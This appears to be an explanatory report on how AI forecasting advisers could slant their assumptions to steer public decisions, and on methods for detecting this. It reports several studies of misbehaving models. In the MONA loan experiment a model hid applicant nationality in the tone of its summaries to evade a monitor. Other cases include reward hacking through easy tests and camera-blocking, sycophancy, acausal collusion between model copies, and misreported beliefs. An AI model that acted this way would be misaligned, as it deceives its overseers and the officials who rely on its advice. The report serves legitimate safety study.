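Scoring an adviser only on answers that nobody reads removes its motive to raise its score by steering the present decision. Consequence-blindness also removes any other motive to choose an answer for its effects, such as simply wanting the city to choose clinics.

An oracle that is blind to its own influence is much harder to build than one with a counterfactual objective. Operators can set a counterfactual objective by choosing which answers to score. To make an oracle blind, they might have to remove its knowledge that people read its forecasts, and it could work that out again from a fact as simple as "machines can make predictions". A public adviser is even harder to blind, because it has to know how councils respond to forecasts to predict how they will carry out a plan.

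They also suggest having the oracle forecast a world in which a simpler program, with a fixed set of probabilities, answers in its place. People in that world still read a forecast, so conditions stay close to real ones. But somebody has to choose the simpler program's probabilities, and a health department that favours clinics could choose them so that the oracle's forecast favours clinics too.

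Myopia removes the motive in the ten-question example. It also stops an oracle from using its current answer to make an earlier forecast come true. Without myopia, an adviser that had predicted 36 thousand vaccinations for the pharmacies might advise against hiring more pharmacists so that the total doesn't exceed its forecast.

A developer could instead define myopia by time, so that the oracle's goals extend only a few days ahead. Rubi and Johannes are not optimistic about this for forecasting, because a forecast would earn a score only if the result arrived within that time, and a vaccination campaign takes months. The oracle could chain many short forecasts, but each one would need its own assumptions about staff and money.

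They also distinguish causal from acausal oracles. A causal oracle considers only what its own answer brings about. An acausal oracle also considers what its choice reveals about the choices of similar systems, such as other copies of the same model, and this can undo myopia. Suppose eleven copies each answer one question. A copy that slants its answer loses 0.0225 but makes each of the other ten questions easier by 0.01. A causal myopic copy answers honestly, because its slant would help only the others. An acausal copy infers that if it slants, the other ten probably will too. It expects to lose 0.0225 from its own slant and gain 0.1 from theirs. This is the same trade a far-sighted oracle makes, even though the copy's objective covers only one question.

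An oracle that reasons causally lacks this motive for tacit cooperation, but it can still steer the decision through the ordinary effects of its answer. An oracle that ignores both kinds of influence is consequence-blind, because its answer can't affect its objective in any other way.

### What myopia leaves

Neither myopia nor consequence-blindness removes a leaning that doesn't depend on looking ahead.

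| Reason for a slant | Myopic oracle | Consequence-blind oracle |
|---|---|---|
| It makes later questions easier | Removed, if the oracle reasons causally | Removed |
| It makes the present forecast easier to get right | Remains | Removed |
| The oracle wants a particular decision | Remains | Removed |
| The oracle copied a leaning from its training data | Remains | Remains |
| Human raters rewarded a leaning | Remains | Remains as a habit |

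The adviser that steered a city towards a reading app because the app would predictably fail was already myopic, since its whole gain came from the question it was answering.

When several forecasts would each come true if published, as with the startup, a myopic oracle that maximises its expected score picks the one with the most predictable result. In an example from Rubi and Johannes, it would publish 80% rather than 30%, because the expected quadratic penalty is 0.16 at 80% and 0.21 at 30%. They suggest that self-fulfilling forecasts will usually predict outcomes that look good to readers, because people who learn that an action will end badly tend to abandon it. This is less reassuring when a city compares two plans, since a harsh forecast for the plan it rejects never has to come true.

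Myopia also leaves in place any stake the adviser has in the decision itself. If a firm that sells insulation instructs its adviser to promote insulation, the adviser can do so in its current answer, even if it is built to ignore later questions.

A model can copy biases from its training data without having any motive. Language models first learn to predict the next word of human writing. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that because people have goals, a model that imitates them can take on goals that the prompt never mentions. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitation could explain why some models break safety rules to protect other AIs, which serves no purpose of the user's. Good calibration does not fix this, because a model may accurately predict how likely a consultant is to write that experienced crews will be available, while the city needs to know how likely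 the crews are to be available.

Ratings create a leaning just as directly. Suppose a developer adds a human rating to the accuracy score, and raters give an extra 0.05 to reports that sound hopeful about tutoring. The slant still lowers the accuracy score by 0.0225, but the higher rating more than makes up for it on the same question, so even a perfectly myopic adviser slants.

### MONA: approval in place of later rewards

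Researchers at Google DeepMind have tested short-sighted training on systems that take several steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, started from reinforcement learning, a method that trains a system by rewarding what it does. Ordinarily an action gets credit for rewards that arrive later. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", replaces those later rewards with an overseer's opinion:

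ordinary training: r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …

MONA: r₁ + approval₁

The overseer judges how useful the action will be in the long run, without seeing what happens next. The system can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

A loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues resembles the case of an adviser slanting its assumptions. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model rewrote each loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. The researchers invented the applications so that cash flow indicated the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality indicated it every time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

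Under ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet its average penalty stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. It had learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary. For a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, it wrote approvingly of a very low debt-to-income ratio. For an English teacher with identical finances, it warned that she had very little disposable income. A reviewer who read only one of these summaries would have had trouble detecting the teacher's nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the model's score fell sharply, which shows that its decisions depended on nationality. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and the change hardly affected its score.

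The monitor probably did not cause the model to conceal nationality. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the model still concealed it. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training began.

In a second experiment, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests. The model trained with MONA wrote programs that earned a lower measured reward but did better on thorough tests that the researchers held back. A third experiment used a small grid in which an agent could block a camera and score twice. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) took the final rates for one version from the published data. Under ordinary training, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7%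 of the time. Under MONA, it never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

A developer could train a city's adviser in the same way if the adviser lists its assumptions about staffing and timing before it recommends a plan. The overseer would judge the list separately from the recommendation, so the adviser would gain nothing from assumptions that help only the recommendation.

Much then depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA removes the incentive to influence later states and rewards, but not the incentive to influence the overseer's approval. They say it can't prevent sycophancy, in which a model tells people what they want to hear within a single answer. An overseer who likes mobile clinics may approve of favorable assumptions about them.

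The overseer can't simply wait for results either. When the researchers calculated approval by letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task and measuring how well it did, the hidden use of nationality returned. They warn that a prediction market could fail in a similar way, because traders who noticed the hidden signal would correctly forecast a high reward and recommend approval. A city would like to judge advice by what happened afterwards, but if the adviser's training includes those results, the adviser can again learn to produce them by means nobody approved.

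Expert approval of every step would also be expensive, so Heath tried a program that learned to imitate it. With the best version, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes this low rate to too little training, since the agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original. The absence of cheating is weak evidence, because an agent that seldom completes a task has also had little chance to learn how to cheat.

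Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025. Using it means losing good strategies that the overseer can't understand along with bad ones, and they thought the risks were still low enough that monitoring was the better choice.

### Scientist AI

Scientist AI is designed to come closer to ignoring the consequences of its outputs entirely. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build it. The system's central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true.

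According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, every question has one correct probability, given a set of data and a starting weight for each possible theory of the world. The starting weights favour theories with short descriptions, and theories that explain the data well then gain weight. The paper applies this to details that a question omits. To work out from wet grass whether it has rained, the system must consider whether someone turned on a sprinkler, and add up the possibilities, weighting each by its probability.

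For a county's insulation plan, the Predictor would do the same with crews, budgets and starting dates. The evidence would determine the weights on the different versions of the plan, so an ideal Predictor could not choose favorable assumptions for one plan and unfavorable ones for another. A real one only approximates this, because the sum has too many terms to calculate. If a plan is new, the data provide little evidence about who will carry it out, so the starting weights matter more. A preference for short descriptions may not be neutral here, because "the work starts on the planned date" is simpler to describe than any particular delay.

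LawZero wants to label the Predictor's training data so that the Predictor doesn't copy the leanings in it. Bengio and colleagues separate direct measurements and proven results from communication acts, which record only that somebody said something. An agency's claim that its crews were experienced would enter the data as a fact about what the agency said. Whether the crews were experienced would be a separate, unobserved variable, which the Predictor would have to estimate from all its other information, including how reliable the agency has been. This seems the most direct remedy proposed so far for copied leanings. It would help least where enthusiasts wrote all the reports on a type of plan and nobody measured the results. Bengio and colleagues specify what the labelling must achieve but do not yet provide a finished method.

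The other main requirement, consequence-invariance, is meant to keep training from rewarding the Predictor for steering events. In LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, developers would train the Predictor on a fixed set of data and never reward it for anything its published answers bring about. The Predictor can still forecast the effects of an answer if someone asks.

A developer who runs several versions of an adviser and keeps the one whose published forecasts came true most often is selecting, perhaps unknowingly, for versions that steer people towards predictable plans. Bengio and colleagues forbid this kind of selection, though it is common practice at software companies. They allow the developer to add the results to the data for a later version, as ordinary observations.

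Their 2026 paper also proves a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those that fit the training objective equally well, before training favours any of them. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If one in a million were dangerous and training could raise the share at most a hundredfold, the chance of training producing a dangerous one would be at most one in ten thousand. These figures are illustrative. Bengio and colleagues argue that R and C are small but do not measure them.

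The argument that R is small applies to harms that require many errors to line up, but it takes very few errors to slant a comparison of two plans. In the vaccination example, the ranking reversed when four weights, for staffing and timing under each plan, each moved from 50% to 66% in the clinics' favour. If a Predictor misjudged each of those weights by 16 points in a random direction, all four errors would favour clinics one time in sixteen. For fifty errors, the chance would be about one in a quadrillion. Bengio and colleagues' theorem excludes harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes, so it offers a city little protection against a wrong ranking. Consequence-invariance is more useful to the city because it removes a reason for such errors to keep favouring the same kind of plan.

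No published experiment tests whether a trained Scientist AI behaves as intended. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail that blocks risky actions by other AI systems. In 2025, LawZero planned to build such a guardrail first by further training an existing model, and only later to train a system from scratch. A product built on an existing model could keep that model's tendencies.

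### Would training produce such an oracle, and how would anyone know?

Rubi and Johannes think that training plausibly produces myopia by default, as long as an oracle's answers in training affect neither later questions nor their results. They also give a reason to expect honesty. An oracle that maximises its score has to calculate the same estimate as one that simply reports it, and then work out which report would score best. This extra work never improves the score in training, so the simpler procedure has an advantage.

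In a LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Raymond D objected that the paper draws too sharp a line between systems that pursue goals and systems that only predict. A program trained to classify chess moves by quality becomes a chess player as soon as somebody treats its outputs as moves. He thought people could easily turn an oracle into an agent by accident if they fed its answers into some consistent process. A city that always adopts the plan with the higher forecast is following such a process, so any systematic error in the forecasts would lead to a systematic pattern in its decisions.

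Another participant replied that whether an oracle is an agent depends on how its outputs are chosen, not on what users do with them. An agent chooses outputs to bring about a particular result, so it has to change them if it expects people to respond differently. If a county board always did the opposite of what its adviser recommended, an adviser that wanted the insulation programme would have to argue against it. An oracle that answers according to what is true would give the same forecast however the board responded to advice, leaving aside forecasts that affect their own accuracy.

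The reply is convincing about an oracle that meets this description, but it assumes that the developer has managed to build one. The same participant placed training methods on a spectrum by how likely they are to produce a powerful agent. In this view, a system that learns from a company's share price over many years, taking several actions a second, will almost certainly become one. A system whose training depends only on its own outputs is much less likely to, because its training did not select it for causing results. Raymond D agreed that moving toward the second kind of training helps, but doubted that the protections would hold for systems far more capable than people. A further comment raised the possibility that less agent-like training needs more computing power to reach the same ability, and that the extra computing power restores some of the agency. Nobody in the discussion had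 measured either effect.

Good behaviour in training can't show whether a predictor ignores consequences, because a clever acausal oracle would answer historical questions exactly as a causal one does. Rubi and Johannes conclude that current methods can neither guarantee nor evaluate myopia. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning creates. If the developer has given the model a character, the model may pursue that character's aims even without that incentive.

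Bengio and colleagues would make the Predictor's reasoning easier to inspect by adding a component called the Explainer, which would list the unobserved facts behind an answer. The Predictor would then give each one a probability. For tutoring, the list might include "at least forty tutors will apply: 65%". The council would see this assumption, which most advisers wouldn't show, but a reviewer might still find 65% reasonable. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the Explainer could miss beliefs that the system can't put into words.

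A model that can recognise training might also behave myopically only during training. In the one experiment on LawZero's research page, Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed the internal signals of language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They switched some signals off, as developers sometimes do during training, or added random noise, as developers sometimes do when a model is in use. The models could identify the sentence where the disturbance occurred, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn from examples in the prompt to distinguish the two kinds of disturbance. Fornasiere and colleagues discuss the possibility that a model could use this ability to recognise training even when nothing in the text reveals it. They did not test whether any model changes its answers in response.

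## Tests for slanted assumptions

A city usually can't inspect how a developer trained its adviser, but it can test the adviser's answers. Each test needs something the city may lack, such as a long record of similar decisions or a good guess at the goal the adviser may be steering toward.

### Comparing forecasts with results

The city can keep a record of what the adviser forecast for each plan it adopted and what the plan achieved. Repeated shortfalls can suggest that the adviser is slanted, but they don't prove it, because plans chosen on honest forecasts also fall short on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named and analysed this effect.

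Suppose that two plans would each vaccinate 40 thousand people. An honest adviser's forecasts miss by random amounts with a standard deviation of 10 thousand, and are too high as often as too low. The city adopts the plan with the higher forecast, which is more likely to be one that erred upwards. On average, the forecast for the adopted plan is too high by

10 / √π ≈ 5.6 thousand

The curse is stronger when there are more options. The average disappointment is 8.5 thousand with three equally good plans and about 20 thousand with thirty. The curse is weaker when some plans really are better than others. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to: “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (2007) considers three options, each better than the next by one standard deviation of the forecast error, and corrects the average disappointment from 0.22 standard deviations in their original paper to 0.54. In the vaccination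 example, where the pharmacies (plan B) are really 6 thousand ahead of the mobile clinics (plan A), the average disappointment would still be about 5.2 thousand.

A slant of 5 thousand is therefore easy to mistake for the ordinary curse. The table shows what a city would find if two plans were equally good and the adviser's forecasts had the same random errors as before.

| Adviser | Chance that the city adopts its favourite | Average disappointment (thousands) |
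|---|---|---|
| Honest | 50% | 5.6 |
| Raises the forecast for its favourite by 5 thousand | 64% | 8.5 |
| Lowers the forecast for the rival by 5 thousand | 64% | 3.5 |

The adviser that talks down the rival has a better record than the honest one. Even the adviser that exaggerates is hard to catch. The city would need about 35 decisions before the difference between 8.5 and 5.6 reached two standard errors, and it would also have to know what figure to expect from an honest adviser.

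To correct for expected disappointment, Smith and Winkler treat each forecast as uncertain evidence and combine it with a prior, an estimate made before seeing the forecast. If comparable programmes average 43,000 vaccinations, and their true results vary about as much as the forecasts err, the city should move each forecast halfway to 43,000. A forecast of 50,000 becomes 46,500, and a forecast of 36,000 becomes 39,500. This removes the expected disappointment if the forecasts are not slanted. If they are, it doesn't change the ranking, because both forecasts move the same fraction of the way to the average.

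The correction can change the ranking if some forecasts are less reliable than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a LessWrong post, illustrated this with boxes of coins. One box holds 50 coins and is labelled correctly. Nine others hold 45 each, but their labels have large random errors, and the highest reads 60. The box labelled 50 is therefore the best choice. An adviser could exploit the correction by describing the forecast for its favourite plan as precise, so that the city adjusts it less. Another commenter objected that it is unclear which prior to use. A reference class of past projects could supply one, but somebody has to choose the class.

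A good record of accuracy doesn't protect the city either. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated a programme that assigns refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. They built the simulation so that no assignment could do better than chance. They then followed a published method, which trains a model on past placements, uses it to choose new ones, and uses model predictions again to estimate the benefit. With this method, they estimated employment gains of around 60%. Published estimates for real refugee matching range from 22% to 75%.

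The real programmes may still achieve something, but these results show that the method would report a large gain either way. Bastani and colleagues also prove that the method can report false gains even when the model is accurate and well calibrated and the analyst uses separate data for choosing and evaluating. A model can have small errors across past placements and large ones in the unusual placements it predicts will do best. Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from decisions optimised with data, and 53 of them relied on a model in this way.

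The safer method that Bastani and colleagues describe uses past decisions made at random. The analyst looks only at the cases where the random decision matched the one the new policy would make, and records their outcomes. To use this method, a city would run both plans in randomly chosen districts, which would also produce results for the plan it would otherwise have rejected.

### The swap test

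The city can run a swap test before any results come in. It asks about the same plans twice, changing only what the adviser stands to gain, and compares the answers. For example, it could tell one copy of the adviser that its sponsor leases vans for mobile clinics and another that its sponsor owns pharmacies. An honest adviser should put the clinics ahead or behind by the same margin both times, apart from random variation.

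The city needs many pairs of answers, because a language model can answer differently when asked the same thing twice. Suppose that revealing the stake improves the favourite's position by 5 thousand on average, compared with hiding it, and that the difference varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 10 thousand. The number of pairs required is about

((1.96 + 0.84) × 10 / 5)² ≈ 32

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the slant. A slant half as large would need about four times as many pairs. If the adviser slants equally in both directions, reversing the stake takes a quarter as many pairs as hiding it, because the difference between the two answers doubles.

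The test can catch slants that pass review, as many of the confirmation-seeking AI analyses did. It checks only whether the assumptions change with the stake, not whether any of them is reasonable. It also catches assumptions that are the same in read and unread predictions, which a comparison of the two would miss.

The main weakness of changing the sponsor as a test is that the city has to guess why the adviser might favour a plan. If the adviser favours mobile clinics because human raters liked ambitious plans, changing the sponsor will make no difference, and the adviser will pass. Hiding the favoured feature, by calling the clinics "plan 1" and removing the word "mobile", may not work either, because the adviser needs to know about the vans to forecast their results and can recognise the clinics from that.

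A stake acquired in training is even harder to reverse, because every copy of the model has it. A developer could train a second version with the opposite reward and compare the two. This would be expensive, and the versions might differ in other ways.

A difference between the answers isn't always a slant. A sponsor that leases vans might make vans easier to obtain, which would be a good reason to expect the clinics to start on time. The prompt should therefore describe a stake that wouldn't affect how anyone carried out the plans. It should also look like an ordinary request, so the adviser doesn't recognise it as a test.

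The test is of little use for a single major decision, such as whether to build a flood barrier. The city can ask a hundred fresh copies of the adviser the same question, which would show whether the stake written into the prompt changes the answer. This would not reveal a preference that all the copies share. The city could also test the adviser on 32 smaller projects, but the adviser may be honest about projects such as bus shelters and still not be honest about the barrier.

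### Fixing the assumptions first

The city can ask for the assumptions before it names the plans. It might ask how likely a new health programme is to fill its nursing posts and start on schedule, record the answers, and only then ask about clinics and pharmacies. An adviser that doesn't know which plans are under discussion can't assume good staffing for one and poor staffing for the other. Someone must then check that the final forecasts use the recorded figures, since an adviser may ignore them, as Claude Code often ignored its own rules in the immigration experiment.

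This works only for details that both plans share, since a question about hiring van drivers would reveal the mobile clinics.

As with the bets on a coin, requiring the same assumption for every plan can still favour one of them. Suppose that the clinics depend heavily on nurses and the pharmacies hardly at all, while their average results are still 40 and 46 thousand:

| Staffing, the same for both plans | Plan A, clinics | Plan B, pharmacies |
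|---|---|---|
| Full | 55 | 49 |
| Even chance of full or poor | 40 | 46 |
| Poor | 25 | 43 |

An adviser that favours the clinics could propose that everyone assume full staffing. This sounds neutral, even generous to both sides, but it puts the clinics ahead by 6 thousand. Agreeing on a probability of full staffing is better than assuming it, because the forecast then accounts for posts that stay empty. The clinics are then ahead only if that probability is above 75%. The city can ask for this threshold and compare it with its own hiring records, which is much easier than judging two separate forecasts.

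Researchers use preregistration, a public commitment to a method before the data exist, to prevent a similar kind of selection. Preregistration doesn't work well for studies that use a language model as a measuring instrument, because a researcher can try hundreds of prompts on the model first and then register the one that gave the desired result. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose registering the prompts, settings, analysis and a list of eligible model families, then using the first eligible model released afterwards, so that nobody can tune the prompts on that model before registering them.

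They tried this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether an AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries and decided which day had fewer calories. The second day had fewer about half the time. The researchers used 11 combinations of prompts and settings with 20 models, and counted a false finding if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the second day at least 53% of the time. The next model failed to repeat the false finding in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. Thomas and colleagues also preregistered their own experiment in March 2026, in which six of the seven combinations that had produced a false finding on the previous model failed to do so on the next one.

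The threshold for the diaries was low. A result of 53 out of 100 could easily be luck, and luck wouldn't carry over to the next model. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the method blocks accidental findings than that it protects against a strong, deliberate slant. Waiting for a newer model without committing to a prompt would not have been enough, since four of the six models released after the preregistration still gave a false finding with at least one combination.

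A city could use the same procedure to restrain its own officials. A health department that wants mobile clinics might reword its question until the adviser recommends them. If it had to register the wording and put it to the next eligible model, it would have less to gain from rewording. The delay would be short, because the median wait between eligible models was about ten days. The procedure would not remove a preference that successive models share, such as the one for AI that all the models showed in the salary and degree estimates.

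### Listing every defensible combination

The adviser can report the result under every set of assumptions instead of choosing one. Statisticians call this a multiverse analysis. In the original vaccination example, the city would see ranges of 30 to 50 thousand for the clinics and 36 to 56 thousand for the pharmacies, instead of the slanted comparison of 50 thousand to 36 thousand.

The result then depends heavily on who draws up the list. An adviser that favours the clinics could leave out a late start for them and an early start for the pharmacies. The ranges would become 38 to 50 for the clinics and 36 to 48 for the pharmacies, so the clinics would look better at both ends. The report would still appear thorough because it gives two ranges. Thomas and colleagues make the same objection to robustness checks in research, since an analyst who picks the checks can pick ones that agree with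 the main result.

People seem to benefit from seeing alternatives. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) showed 48 people with some training in statistics the results of analyses run by an AI agent. The analyses examined whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs and whether larger groups of capuchin monkeys win more fights. For each question, nine defensible analyses gave results ranging from negative to positive. Participants gave an estimate, saw either one extreme result or several results, and then estimated again.

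People who saw several analyses gave the extreme results 0.28 less weight, on a scale where 0 means ignoring a result and 1 means adopting it completely. Their final estimates were also closer to the middle of the nine results. They spent over two minutes longer on the task and found it harder. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked what participants would try next, only six named a specific alternative variable or statistical model. A city council that receives a single forecast is probably no more likely to think of the versions it wasn't shown.

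Showing nine analyses helped little more than showing three, so a council with limited time could look at only three. But the three in the study had the lowest, middle and highest results of the nine, so the researchers had to know all nine before they could choose them. An adviser with a stake in the decision could choose a less representative three. Readers can misuse the list too. One participant picked the analysis that best matched what they already believed, and officials who want clinics could do the same.

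Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*, tried to make such lists more complete. Their system breaks the answer to an open question into a series of decisions, shows the options for each one, and lets the user switch between options to see where each leads. A checking model looks for plausible options missing from each decision, and a repair agent adds any that the model finds. The researchers worked with one expert in each of three fields (philosophy, poetry and judging how AI assistants should respond), and the system's checks agreed with the experts on 91% of test cases. The 15 participants in the user study said the system helped them see the decisions behind an answer.

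For a public plan, the missing option might be a shortage of nurses. Ye and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write, check and repair the lists. If a model tends to overlook the weaknesses of a certain kind of plan, it may overlook them again when checking. Their system also produced an average of 60 decisions and 140 answers for a philosophical question, far more than a council would read, so somebody would have to choose which ones to present.

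### A second adviser with the opposite stake

The city can tell a second adviser to make the best defensible case for the pharmacies, which gives that adviser a reason to look for what the first one left out. If both advisers slant as far as they can, the first reports 50 for the clinics and 36 for the pharmacies, and the second reports 30 and 56. Together, the two reports give the city the full range for each plan.

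Averaging the two reports gives the honest figures of 40 and 46 only because the advisers slanted their reports equally in opposite directions. If the second adviser is honest and reports 40 and 46, the averages are 45 and 41, and the city chooses the clinics. In this example, the second adviser's slant has to be more than 40% as strong as the first's for the city to choose the pharmacies. The city can't measure either slant, so it can't tell whether the averages are fair.

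The advisers' disagreements are more useful than the averages because they show the city which assumptions to check. The city can ask both advisers for their assumptions and list those that differ, which here are the staffing and start date of each plan. It can then call nursing agencies and pharmacies about these four points instead of reviewing two long reports in full.

Like the swap test, this test requires guessing the first adviser's preference. Two copies of one model may also share a bias that a prompt only partly overcomes. If both plans would fail for the same reason, such as a shortage of vaccine, mentioning it would do little to help either adviser's case.

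### Comparing what an adviser states with what it does

An adviser's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to its real assumptions. Ye and colleagues note that a model's written reasoning is often unfaithful to the computation that produced its answer. An adviser's choices can provide separate evidence. If it says that forty tutors will probably apply but books interviews for only twenty when asked in another session to plan the recruitment, it may not have reported what it expects.

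Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a formal test in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a certain illness. In a separate session, they gave the model the same facts and asked it to diagnose the illness, rule it out or decline to decide. If the stated probability reflects all the model's information about the patient, the decision should add no information about who is ill. If a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, but the ones it diagnoses have the disease much more often than the ones it clears, the model must have had information that its 30% estimate left out.

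A second condition is that as the stated probability rises, the model's choices should shift towards actions that suit a sick patient. Yamin and colleagues prove that these two conditions are essentially all an outsider can test from stated probabilities, choices and outcomes without making assumptions about the model's objective.

The researchers tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning on heart disease, diabetes, fever and crying infants. All 16 combinations of model and illness failed the first condition, though for most models the failure was small. Knowing the decision as well as the stated probability reduced the error in predicting illness by about 5% for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 with more reasoning, 6% for GPT-5 with less reasoning, and 15% for Llama. The second condition had only one clear violation.

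Yamin and colleagues say that passing the test would not rule out deliberate misreporting by a sophisticated model. Such a model could choose actions that fit the false probabilities it reports. The test would also miss a slant that training has built into the model's only estimate, because the model would both state that estimate and act on it.

Another of their checks bears directly on implementation assumptions. They asked models for the overall probability of illness, and then for the chance of each value of some further fact about the patient and the probability of illness given that value. The weighted average of the separate answers should equal the overall answer. A city can use this to uncover a hidden weight. Suppose the adviser says that tutoring has a 90% chance of success if forty tutors apply, a 40% chance if they don't, and a 75% chance overall. The weight on forty tutors must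 then be

(75 − 40) / (90 − 40) = 70%

If the adviser, asked in a fresh session, puts the chance of forty tutors at 30%, its overall forecast doesn't follow from its own assumptions. This check doesn't require results, so it also works for rejected plans. But the models in the study were generally much less consistent than ordinary statistical models trained on the same data, so a single mismatch may just reflect that inconsistency. The city should look for mismatches that repeatedly raise the forecasts for one kind of plan and lower them for the other. The check will miss a slanted assumption if the adviser gives the same figure, such as 70%, every time.

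An adviser's choices might also reveal its stake, which the tester has to guess in the swap test. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, used the same models and illnesses to estimate how much weight each model gave to a missed illness, a false alarm or a failure to decide. They fitted these weights to the model's decisions, and separately asked the model what its weights were. The fitted weights accounted for 61% to 82% of the decisions, while the weights the models reported accounted for only 24% to 60%. An adviser's choices are therefore a better guide to its stake than its own description.

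When told which weights to use, most models moved in the requested direction, but some stopped short or went too far, and a minority of cases moved the wrong way. Telling a model to treat both plans equally may similarly reduce a preference without removing it.

To estimate a model's preferences, Yamin and colleagues had to treat its stated probabilities as its real beliefs. They checked that random errors in those probabilities made little difference to the results, but a slant is systematic. If an adviser overstates the clinics' chance of success and then recommends the clinics, its recommendation follows from its stated probabilities, so the method would find no preference for clinics.
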